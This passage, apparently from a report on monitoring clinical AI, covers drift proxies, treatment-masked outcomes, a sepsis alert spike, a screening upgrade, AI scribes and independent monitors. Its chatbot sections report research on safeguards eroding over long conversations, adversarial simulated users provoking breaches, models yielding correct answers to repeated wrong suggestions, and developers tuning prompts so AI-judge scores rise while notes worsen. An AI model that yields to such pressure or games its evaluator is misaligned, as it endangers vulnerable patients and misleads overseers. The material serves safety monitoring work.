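The scores stayed the same to within rounding error, so no patient's result could change. The representation monitor still raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and the score monitor raised none. The representation monitor had detected a real but harmless change.

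Next, they altered the images in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and brightness. Across the two models, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the tests and the score monitor in 52%. They measured harm mainly by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for none). Changes in the representation predicted the harm no better than a guess based on the average harm from other kinds of alteration. The shift in the average probability predicted it much better, with a typical error of 0.007, compared with 0.015 for the guess.

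The result differed for other kinds of harm. When Badea and colleagues looked at the loss of AUC, the average probability did worse than the guess, and a measure based on the representation did best. In 22 of the 60 tests, the models' probabilities became better calibrated. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of error matters to its patients before choosing a proxy.

The researchers also produced the opposite failure in two further models by adding a fixed amount to every patient's scores. This made the probabilities less accurate (a loss of calibration), but the models could still tell sick patients from healthy ones equally well because the order of the patients did not change. The score monitor raised an alarm for both models at the two larger amounts, while the representation monitor raised none in any of the six tests.

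These experiments show that drift and harm do not always occur together, but they cannot show how often one occurs without the other in hospitals. The alterations were artificial, and the two main models had AUCs of 0.733 and 0.714, below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set in advance. Two further models had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772, and the harmless changes gave the same result in them.

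Monitoring inputs and outputs cannot detect a loss of accuracy caused by concept drift, which Dolin and colleagues define as a change in the relation between the inputs and the true result while the inputs stay the same. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input, so if its patients look the same as before, its alert rate, scores, confidence and referrals will too.

Suppose a model uses age and oxygen level to give each of 100 patients with pneumonia a 10% risk of death, for a predicted total of ten deaths. A new variant of the virus then doubles the risk of death at any given age and oxygen level, and 20 patients die. The proxies computed from the model's outputs would not change. In practice, a new variant would probably also change the inputs, for example by bringing in younger patients, but the hospital can't rely on that.

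The evidence supports treating a change in a proxy as a reason to check accuracy, but not as a measurement of accuracy. Badea and colleagues suggest that a change in the representation calls for checking the scanner, image processing and data source, while a signal that tracks harm can justify human review, recalibration or a return to an earlier version.

A hospital can check accuracy without diagnosing every patient. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays* suggests that radiologists could read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has called normal. If they read 300 and find no missed disease, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the X-rays the AI calls normal show disease it missed (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). Small changes are much harder to detect, because doubling the true rate from 0.5% to 1% would raise the expected number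 of misses among 300 X-rays only from 1.5 to 3. Proxies can help by showing when to check more images, such as in the month after a new scanner arrives.

### How treatment hides the answer

Even when outcomes arrive promptly, they can be misleading, because a correct alert looks false in the records if treatment prevents the event.

In this example, the system flags 150 of every 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 100 of the 1,000 would deteriorate, and the system flags 80 of those 100. The table shows what the hospital would measure if staff treated every flagged patient.

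| | Nobody acts on alerts | Treatment prevents half of the events | Treatment prevents three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 53% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of deteriorating patients flagged | 80% | 67% | 50% |

The algorithm is the same in all three columns. As care improves, deteriorations fall from 100 to 40, and the system appears to get worse. The alert rate stays at 15%, so here the proxy reflects the algorithm better than measured accuracy does.

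Retraining on these records can harm patients. Suppose the system alerts when the predicted risk of deterioration reaches 30%. A new version trained on the data in the middle column would predict a risk of only 27% for patients like these and stop flagging them, so they would lose the treatment that had kept the figure low.

Finlayson and colleagues give statins as an example of a treatment that makes older models of heart risk inaccurate, and recommend retraining on data from after the treatment came into use. Retraining this way is sensible when patients will get the treatment whatever the model predicts, but risky when the model's alert triggers the treatment.

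The bias can also make alerts look more accurate than they are. Noori and colleagues found that laboratory testing increased after BEACON's alerts, and more tests can uncover mild disease that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

One remedy is to run the system silently before using it, which Finlayson and colleagues suggest for new clinical settings. Staff cannot act on alerts they do not see, so the hospital gets a baseline like the first column of the table. The baseline becomes less useful as patients and practice change.

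A hospital could also permanently withhold a random share of alerts and give those patients usual care. If it withheld one in ten in the middle column, 15 flagged patients per 1,000 would go without the extra treatment, and about eight of them would deteriorate instead of four. An ethics committee might well refuse that. The estimate would also be imprecise at first, since eight out of 15 is compatible with a true rate from 27% to 79%.

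Statistical correction avoids withholding treatment. If trials show that treatment prevents a fraction *e* of events, the hospital can estimate how many there would have been without it:

events without treatment = observed events / (1 − *e*)

With 40 observed events and *e* = 0.5, the corrected count is 80 events, which gives the true figure of 53%. But if the hospital assumes *e* = 0.3, it gets about 57 events and concludes that only 38% of alerts are correct, so underestimating the benefit makes the algorithm look less accurate than it is.

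Reviewers can judge a sample of alerts using only the information available at the time, without knowing what happened afterwards. This is slow, and experts disagree about borderline cases, but it does not require anyone to go untreated. Counting treatment as the outcome is quick but unreliable, because if staff treat everyone who is flagged, every alert will count as correct.

All of these methods except silent running need a record of who saw the alert and what they did. Noori and colleagues propose a log with fields for the user, the output and the outcome, including whether staff gave the suggested treatment. The log can also note how strongly the recommendation is linked to the outcome, because the two are often days apart.

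### Sepsis alerts in April 2020

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts, made by the electronic records supplier Epic Systems, because nurses had reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first patient with COVID-19 three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later reconstructed what happened there and in three other health systems. They aligned the records by the date of the first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

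| Week, relative to the first case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, partly because the hospitals had fewer patients. After one week, the number of alerts was still normal, so the fall in patients explained the whole rise. If alerts had stayed at 953 a day, the share would have reached 14% by the third week, which accounts for a little under half of the increase. The rest came from 410 additional alerts a day, a rise of 43%.

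The two published accounts interpret the alerts differently. Finlayson and colleagues call them spurious. They say the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the hospital's AI committee withdrew the model. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They note that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and many of the extra alerts could have been correct. The increase in alerts also varied between hospitals and was more consistent in the larger ones.

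The alert counts are not enough to settle this, but switching the alerts off was defensible either way. Wong and colleagues point out that even correct alerts disrupt care when staff are short, and that hospitals had designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit COVID-19. The records do not show how many patients with bacterial sepsis went unnoticed for longer after the alerts stopped.

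The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* recommends watching alert volume, both to protect staff from alert fatigue and to find out whether a shift in the data is affecting accuracy. Tools for checking accuracy have since improved. Noori and colleagues have tried their log in four deployments, and in New York it showed that an AI for predicting missed appointments became less accurate in severe weather. But they report that no widely adopted standard yet records each use of AI in clinical care, which means many hospitals facing a similar spike in alerts today would still have to reconstruct it afterwards.

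### A software upgrade in Scottish breast screening

The breast-screening AI whose recall rate tripled after an equipment upgrade is a clearer test case because the patients had not changed. Researchers ran the AI, a commercial product called Mia, on 55,916 past screens from the Grampian region, taken between April 2016 and March 2019. At the manufacturer's preset threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

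The manufacturer then calculated a new threshold for the site. With that threshold, the recall rate jumped on each of four mammography machines, on a different date for each. Each jump coincided with an upgrade of that machine's software from version 1.7 to 1.8, as recorded in the image files. Monthly recall was between 8% and 13% on the old version and between 24% and 39% on the new one.

The machines were upgraded on different dates, and a change in the women attending would not have followed that schedule. As a second comparison, the first human reader's monthly recall rate was 3.8% to 6.9% before the upgrade and 2.5% to 7.9% after it. In this case, the rise in the positive rate did indicate a real loss of performance, with many more false alarms. The Michigan hospital had no such comparison, since COVID-19 reached all its wards at about the same time.

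The remedy, a separate threshold for each software version, lowered the AI's overall recall rate to 13.0%. With these thresholds, the AI would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening. The first human reader flagged 261 but recalled only 5.4% of women. The evaluation was retrospective, so no woman was recalled because of the AI.

The case has since become a standard example for regulators. Rotalinti and colleagues use it to show that small technical changes need documentation, and that thresholds may need recalibrating for each software version. Luis and colleagues set their charts to detect a doubling of the odds. A rise from 10% to 30% nearly quadruples the odds, so these charts could probably catch such a jump quickly. They would not identify the cause, though, so the hospital would still need a record of every machine's software version.

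### Matching proxies to failures

| Proxy | Failures it can detect | Failures it can miss | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs or internal representation | New scanner, changed laboratory method, unfamiliar patients | Concept drift; small changes that alter the scores | Changes that the AI ignores |
| Alert or positive rate | Faults that push many scores across the threshold | Missed cases balanced by new false alarms | Sicker patients, emptier hospitals, filtered alerts |
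| Distribution of scores | Gradual movement toward the threshold; effects of old test results | Scores that look normal but no longer match the true risk | Case mix and seasons |
| Stated confidence | Images that the AI finds hard to classify | Confident errors | A change in how common the disease is |
| Share referred to humans | Growing uncertainty | Errors in the cases that the AI handles alone | New thresholds |
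| Disagreement with clinicians | Changes in a disease that clinicians recognise | Errors that clinicians share or accept without checking | Experience, workload, difficulty of the cases |
| Override rate | Alerts that staff no longer find useful | Patients for whom there was no alert | Alert fatigue and staffing |

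## Conversational systems and AI judges

Chatbots and AI scribes (software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note) produce text, not a dose or risk score that can be plotted, so someone has to rate the text first. Each rating can cover a whole note or a single turn (one user message and the reply to it), and can be a level of risk, a count of errors or omissions, or a yes or no. A developer can then follow the ratings through one conversation, or compare them between months or between versions of the software.

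Most research on long conversations concerns general-purpose chatbots that people use for mental health support. Tobey, Carr and colleagues noted in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (February 2026) that the FDA had not approved any device using generative AI for mental health. These chatbots therefore usually have no clinician to take over.

### Two movements in one transcript

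A transcript can grow more alarming because the patient is getting worse or because the system's safeguards are weakening as the conversation gets longer. A single rating of how dangerous each exchange looks will rise in both cases.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to rate user messages and chatbot replies separately. The model rates each message on five levels, from no risk to acting on suicidal thoughts, and each reply by whether it recognised the risk, partly recognised it or missed it. The table shows these ratings applied to two invented patients.

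| Turn | Patient A's risk | Reply to A | Patient B's risk | Reply to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Early signs | Recognised | Suicidal thoughts | Recognised |
| 8 | Suicidal thoughts | Recognised | Suicidal thoughts | Partly recognised |
| 14 | Suicidal planning | Recognised | Suicidal thoughts | Missed |

Patient A is getting worse and the chatbot is responding properly. A needs a person urgently, but the software needs no repair. Patient B's condition is the same as at the start, but the chatbot has stopped responding to it. B also needs a person, because the chatbot may not detect it if B gets worse. The developer also has to find the fault, since it is probably affecting other users. Restarting the conversation might restore the safeguards for B but wouldn't help A.

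When it is unclear why a chatbot missed a risk, the developer can give the patient's latest message to a fresh copy of the chatbot, with a short factual summary of what the patient has said so far. If the fresh copy detects the risk, the length or content of the earlier conversation is the likely cause of the miss.

The order of the ratings matters too. Liao and colleagues also give each conversation an overall rating, which is "recognized" if the chatbot recognised the risk in at least 60% of the turns that contained any. A chatbot that recognises suicidal thoughts in the first 12 turns and misses them in the last eight still gets this rating, unless a missed turn is about planning or action, which lowers it. The overall rating is useful for comparing products, but it can hide the deterioration that a trend signal should detect.

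The study ran 960 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, using six products in eight configurations. The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation. The general-purpose chatbots averaged 5.0, with GPT-5.5 at 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 at 1.4.

### Does risk rise with the length of a conversation?

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), concerning behaviour increased from turn to turn. The researchers ran 810 conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with 30 psychological profiles, and an AI model scored every reply from 1 to 10. The rise was steepest for simulated users with mania or psychosis. Each conversation lasted up to ten turns but stopped early if the simulated user drew out a clear safety failure. The conversations that reached later turns were therefore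 the safer ones, which should have lowered the average score for those turns.

The conversations fell into four groups. Risk stayed low in the first and built up gradually in the second, the only group that a trend signal suits well. In the third, risk jumped after the first turn and stayed high, so there was no slope to detect. In the fourth, it rose and then fell, so a warning at the first rise would have called a person to a conversation that was about to recover.

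These simulated users had instructions to provoke unsafe replies, so the rise reflects their pressure as well as the chatbots' weakening. *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this pressure matters. It tested three chatbots with the same 50 virtual patients in conversations of up to 20 turns, ending each one at the first breach of a safety boundary. About half of the breaches were unfounded guarantees, such as telling an anxious patient that they would definitely be fine.

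| How the virtual patient behaved | Conversations with a breach | Average turn of the breach | Average turn if the risk were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a fixed plan that slowly escalated | 87.3% | 9.21 | 7.3 |
| Adapted to each reply and pressed on weak points | 88% | 4.64 | 7.2 |

The last column is calculated from the breach rates. A constant risk of about 10% per turn would produce roughly the same number of breaches in both rows. Under the fixed plan, breaches came later than they would at a constant risk, so the risk per turn rose, but the patient's demands were rising too. Under adaptive pressure, the risk was highest at the start. A rule that hands over every conversation at turn nine would therefore come too late for the most insistent patients. Recording only whether a breach occurred also gives no advance warning, so a trend signal would need a graded rating of how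 far a reply has softened.

Medical questions allow a cleaner test because the facts of the case can stay the same throughout. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) took multiple-choice questions from three clinical collections and introduced the wrong answers one at a time, as a patient might keep asking about other possible diagnoses. They measured *C*ₜ, the share of questions on which a model's position was correct at every turn up to *t*.

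*C*ₜ can fall even if the model is no weaker at turn three than at turn one. A model that resists each wrong suggestion nine times in ten will hold out against three of them only 73% of the time. Weakening shows in the share of remaining correct positions that the model gives up at each turn:

share given up at turn *t* = 1 − *C*ₜ / *C*ₜ₋₁

If this share is steady, more turns simply mean more chances to fail. If it rises, the model is becoming easier to sway.

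On one set of questions, based on American licensing examinations, the 17 models' final accuracy averaged 16.4 percentage points lower than when they saw all the answers at once. When the right answer was removed, so that the model should have abstained by replying "none of the above", the rate of that reply fell by 32.4 points. GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points of accuracy in one comparison but 29.5 points of correct abstention. This matters for handovers because a system that concludes none of the suggestions fits has a reason to refer the patient, and it loses that reason when it accepts a wrong suggestion.

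Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, used a script to keep the user's side of the conversation constant. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 conversations with 17 chatbots. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten recommendations of outside help, and then changed the subject. Every chatbot recommended help at first, in 99.7% of cases in its first reply. The average number of refusals through which a chatbot kept recommending help ranged from 0.01 to 9.94. Eight of the 17 stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Their change was too sudden for any forecast from earlier turns to anticipate.

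Persistence in recommending outside help is a poor measure of safety on its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most persistent chatbot, asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies after the change of subject. The four Claude models rarely persisted, but they asked about safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. A monitor that tracked only one of these behaviours would rank the chatbots very differently from one that tracked only the other. Nepal and colleagues say it remains unclear how persistent a chatbot should be.

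### What developers say about long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

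Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company also said the updated model was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) deals mainly with users whose risk becomes clear only gradually. It describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses in later conversations. These notes make it possible to detect a deterioration spread over several days, which no single transcript would show.

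OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, and in those about harm to others by 16%. It does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests were internal and used deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often safeguards fail in ordinary use.

### Monitoring by an AI judge

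*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* reports that one company's scribe drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week. People cannot rate every turn or note by hand at that scale, so developers use AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria. Such judges produced all the ratings in the chatbot experiments above, except those of Guo and colleagues, who could compare answers with an answer key.

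A judge's ratings are uncertain. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their judge with 27 clinicians on 488 ratings of single turns. The correlation was 0.49, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two clinicians rating the same turn. That is good enough to compare averages over hundreds of conversations, but weak grounds for deciding from one turn that a particular patient needs a person. Liao and colleagues had six experts check the definitions their judge used, but that does not show whether its ratings are accurate.

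AI judges are especially poor at detecting omissions. Across eight designs cited in *When evaluation becomes intervention*, judges did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed, although they detected added or altered content well. Their detection of omissions partly recovered when they checked each fact in the transcript against the note.

The paper gives the example of a scribe whose notes start leaving out follow-up instructions, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't cover those instructions, its scores will stay steady while the notes get worse. When unsafe notes are rare, a judge can miss them and still have high overall agreement with clinicians, just as a model can miss cancers and still have high accuracy.

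*When evaluation becomes intervention* therefore proposes that clinicians audit a random sample of cases, and that hospitals plot how often the clinicians disagree with the judge on a CUSUM chart. The paper reports no trial of such a chart and acknowledges that the feasibility and benefits of its requirements still need testing.

Suppose clinicians audit 40 notes a week and normally disagree with the judge on 10% of them. The scribe then starts dropping instructions, and disagreement rises to 20%. With the settings used earlier for the alert rate, the CUSUM would signal after about four weeks on average. If the clinicians audited ten notes a week, it would take nine or ten weeks.

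The chart should show separate counts for notes that the judge passed but clinicians failed and for the reverse. Otherwise, a fall in false alarms could cancel out a rise in missed omissions. Clinicians have to rate the notes without seeing the judge's verdict, or they may come to agree with it.

When disagreement rises, either the scribe or the judge may have changed. To find out which, the hospital can keep a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already rated and have the judge rescore them at intervals. Because the notes stay the same, a lasting change in their scores must come from the judge.

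| Judge's scores on the fixed notes | Clinicians' ratings of new notes | Judge's scores on new notes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Falling | Falling | The scribe or the mix of patients has changed, and the judge detects it |
| Steady | Falling | Steady | The notes are getting worse in a way the judge misses |
| Changed | Steady | Changed | The judge has changed |

A hospital that changes its judge needs a new baseline, because even small changes to a judge can have large effects. In an audit of three commercial scribes, which the same paper cites, rewording the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated part of their study with an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic models as the user and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score for concerning behaviour rose from 1.02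 to 1.9, though it was still the lowest of any chatbot.

Judge scores lose their value for monitoring if the developer also uses them to improve the system. A team that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one will favour notes that score well, even if they contain errors the judge can't detect. The scores can then rise while the notes stay the same or get worse. *When evaluation becomes intervention* recommends testing each such change on cases not used in development, with assessors who do not know which version produced each note.

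### Hyperscribe, a deployed scribe

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical monitors its AI scribe, Hyperscribe, in use. Hyperscribe works inside the electronic record and turns the audio of a consultation into structured entries for the patient's chart, such as a diagnosis or a prescription order. Canvas Medical funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

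The company tests each new version on the same 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. Twenty clinicians listed what a good note for each case should contain, and an AI judge scores the notes against those lists.

| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | More structured data | 83.6% | 50.0% |
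| 4 | Separate handling of each note section | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Latest versions of the underlying models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple steps | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Three rounds of engineering moved the median by less than one point, while updating the underlying OpenAI and Anthropic models moved it by more than 11. The size of the gain depends on the judge. The company accepted a list of criteria only if the judge, using it, scored the clinician's preferred note above the worst one in three separate runs. This excludes lists the judge can't apply, but it may also exclude failings the judge can't detect. Clinicians found treatment plans particularly hard to turn into criteria.

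The company tracked clinicians' comments during live use. In September 2025, 79% of the comments reported errors and 14% were positive. By December, 30% reported errors and 45% were positive. The shift is consistent with the fixes the company made, such as new instructions for distinguishing the patient's words from a relative's. But early users made only 107 comments in three months, and without the number of consultations, the percentages can't show that errors per consultation fell.

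Shah and colleagues also measured technical performance. The median processing time for a segment of audio was 8.1 seconds. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to generate a note had at least one error, but automatic retries recovered most of them, and 99.6% of attempts eventually succeeded.

The completion rate can hide a growing problem, as blood sugar can under an insulin pump. If first-attempt errors doubled to 13.2% and retries still recovered the same proportion of them, completion would fall only to 99.2%. The problem would appear much sooner in the number of retries.

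### Silent updates by suppliers

Canvas Medical chose when to update Hyperscribe's underlying models, but hospitals and patients often have no such choice. Liao and colleagues point out that companion apps and the models beneath them change without public version numbers. The supplier of an AI judge may also replace the underlying model and keep the product's name.

A model update changes scores in a single step, so a straight-line forecast misleads, as it does after a sudden pump fault, and a Shewhart chart works better. If the supplier releases the update to a few users at a time, the pooled scores will change gradually even though each user experienced a sudden change. The log therefore needs to record the model version for every conversation or note, where the supplier discloses it.

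If the supplier doesn't disclose changes, the hospital can run a fixed test set on a schedule, even when nothing seems to have changed. The full Hyperscribe test cost about $3,600 per version. At that rate, a monthly run on 100 of the cases would cost about $440 and would probably reveal a change as large as the one between versions 4 and 5, but not a loss of one or two points. Each case needs several runs because the same model can answer the same question differently.

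For chatbots, the test set has to contain whole conversations. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, all 17 chatbots would have passed a test of only the first reply. The researchers also compared five chatbots with their previous versions, and in every pair the newer one was quicker to stop recommending outside help. Weilnhammer and colleagues, who scored concerning behaviour more broadly, found that newer versions were generally safer, except for Grok. An update can evidently improve one behaviour and weaken another, so an overall score may not change.

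A scripted user makes versions easy to compare because every version receives the same messages. A simulated user who reacts to the replies is more realistic, but its messages change when the system's replies do. Fixed tests also become less informative over time, since developers may tune their models to them, deliberately or not. Both teams tested through a developer's programming interface, and such tests can miss changes that affect only the consumer app, such as new hidden instructions or a different safety filter.

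## Who watches: the system itself, an independent monitor or a clinician

A clinical AI system can monitor itself, or a separate system or a clinician can monitor it, and each of these monitors misses different problems. An insulin pump monitors itself when it prompts for a blood test after seven hours at its maximum rate. A scribe's notes can be graded by a separate AI judge, and a nurse can look at the pump on her rounds.

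| Who watches | Main advantage | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system itself | Has every internal value at once | Errors in its own sensors, data and assumptions | Little beyond the original design |
| An independent monitor | Can use another sensor, model or data source | Cases that are hard for both; anything its designers left out | Equipment, upkeep and warnings that conflict with the first system's |
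| A clinician | Knows about the stopped feed or the loose needle | Slow changes, events between checks, errors by a system she trusts | Staff time |

Most hospitals will need more than one of these three to watch a clinical AI. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into a real-time layer, a systemic layer and a compliance layer. In its example of an AI that looks for bleeding on brain scans, a radiologist overrides a wrong result for one patient, clinical safety officers look for drift across many patients, and compliance staff enforce rules and contracts. One person can hold more than one role, so a radiologist can both correct results and report a pattern of errors. But if a hospital assigns only the real-time role, nobody is responsible for noticing drift.

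### How a shared fault weakens a second monitor

Suppose an insulin pump's own software misses 100 of every 1,000 unsafe states, and so does a separate monitor. If their misses are independent, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 that the software misses, and both miss the other 10.

Now suppose that both read the same glucose sensor, and that sensor errors cause half of each monitor's misses. Both will miss those 50 cases. In the other 950, each misses 50 for reasons of its own, and they coincide in about three. The total is 53 instead of 10. If *m* is the share that each monitor misses and *c* is the share that both miss because of the common fault:

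missed by both = *c* + (*m* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*)

| Share of each monitor's misses due to the common fault | Unsafe states missed by both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 10% | 18 |
| 25% | 31 |
| 50% | 53 |
| 80% | 80 |

At 80%, the second monitor catches only 20 of the 100 cases that the first one misses, so the hospital loses most of the benefit of having a second monitor.

A second monitor also adds false alarms. If staff respond when either monitor warns, they get nearly all the false alarms of both. If they respond only when both warn, false alarms fall, but even two independent monitors would then miss 190 of the 1,000 unsafe states. When only one monitor warns, the warnings alone can't show which monitor is wrong, so the ward needs to choose a tie-breaker in advance, such as a laboratory blood test.

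The University of York's *2.6.1 Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance for robots and autonomous systems, offers a way to decide what to monitor. Developers list the assumptions their safety argument depends on, and monitor those that could stop being true during use. For the insulin pump, these might include that the sensor is accurate, the line reaches the vein and the feeding record is up to date. A second algorithm that reads the same sensor can't check any of these assumptions, however sophisticated it is, so a simple flow detector on the line could add more safety.

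### Five models that check a brain-haemorrhage detector

Hospitals usually can't see inside a commercial AI product. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI Using an Ensembled Monitoring*, describe a monitor that needs only the answer from the product. The Stanford team trained five neural networks of different designs on 18,370 public head scans. Each network examines the same scan as the commercial detector and gives its own yes or no. What the radiologist is told depends on how many of the five agree with the detector.

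| Detector's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhage | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No haemorrhage | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agree |

The researchers set these thresholds with radiologists, based on the detector's accuracy at each level of agreement. The rule for negative answers is lenient. If the detector reports no haemorrhage but four of the five networks find one, the radiologist gets no warning to be less confident.

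The team tested the monitor on 2,919 past scans from its own hospital, 1,315 of which showed a haemorrhage. An FDA-cleared detector was wrong on 592 scans. At least one network disagreed with it in 454 of those cases, but in the other 138 (23%) all five repeated its error. If the networks' errors were independent and as frequent as the detector's (about one scan in five), we would expect fewer than one such case.

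The errors overlapped because some scans were hard for every model. These scans showed very small bleeds, or features that look like blood, such as calcification and tumours. Shared training data may also have contributed, but Fang and colleagues could not find out whether the manufacturer had used the same public scans.

The published counts also imply that 532 of the detector's 592 errors were missed haemorrhages, and that all five networks missed 117 of them too. The detector and all five networks called 964 scans clear, including those 117, so a unanimous negative result was wrong 12% of the time. Haemorrhages were unusually common in this data set. Where 15% of patients have one, the same error rates would make a unanimous negative result wrong about 3% of the time, compared with about 7% for all the detector's negative results. Agreement therefore makes a negative result more reliable,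 but the researchers warn that it could give clinicians false confidence in the cases where every model fails.

The value of the warnings depends on how common haemorrhage is:

| Patients with a haemorrhage | Positive answers: accuracy gain | Positive answers: false alarms | Negative answers: accuracy gain | Negative answers: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
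| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

A false alarm here is a warning about a correct answer. The gains are relative to the detector's accuracy alone and assume, optimistically, that radiologists correct every error the monitor flags. The 38% gain is so large because more than half of the detector's positive answers would be wrong at that prevalence. For negative answers in the same row, the false alarm figure is larger than the gain. The warnings can still be useful, because a missed brain haemorrhage does far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

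The monitor itself needs maintenance. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, note that it must be trained on labelled scans for each new disease, and that its performance differed by gender, age and racial group. They want policymakers to consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment, because many hospitals could not build such a tool.

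The Stanford team also proposes tracking agreement over days, weeks or months to detect drift, but has not tested this. Agreement would fall if a new scanner misled the detector but not the networks, and would stay the same if the scanner misled all six in the same way.

### Routine checks, alarms and the interval between them

Alarms work between a nurse's visits, but only for conditions that someone has programmed. If an alarm breaks, staff may mistake its silence for a sign that the pump is working properly. Routine checks can reveal both problems, but Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching. A short check with a definite task, such as comparing the pump's reading with a blood test, is likely to work better than an instruction to watch the pump.

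The University of York guidance leaves it to hospitals to set the checking interval. They can start from the fastest credible route to harm. A problem may begin just after a check, so a full interval can pass before anyone sees it. The nurse then still needs the takeover time, and the treatment needs time to work:

longest interval = time from first sign to limit − takeover time − treatment delay

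The times in this example are invented. The takeover time is 10 minutes and the treatment delay is 20.

| Route to harm | Time from first sign to limit | Longest interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feed stops while insulin runs at a high rate | 80 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Sensor begins to read too high | 3 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Insulin leaks from a loose line | 5 hours | 4.5 hours |

Checking every 50 minutes would be enough only if the nurse recognised the problem every time. To allow for one missed sign, the ward would have to check every 25 minutes. Even then, the second check would not be fully independent of the first, because the same nurse would be reading the same display. A two-minute check every 25 minutes takes nearly five minutes an hour for a single pump, which could easily cancel the time that automation saves.

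Fewer routine checks are needed if stopping the feed triggers its own check. Staff know when they stop the feed, so the routine interval no longer has to account for it. The interval then depends on the sensor fault, which requires a check every 2.5 hours, or every 75 minutes to allow for one missed sign.

Some faults develop too fast for any schedule of checks to catch. If a pump could deliver an hour's insulin in a minute, a nurse would have almost no chance of arriving in time, so protection would have to come from an automatic stop.

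The same reasoning applies to pooled data. If a control chart signals the day after a quarterly meeting and nobody looks at it until the next one, a system that handles 200 patients a day will handle about 18,000 more before anyone discusses the signal. Signals therefore need to trigger an alert to a named person as well as go to the committee's routine review.

### How well clinicians supervise AI

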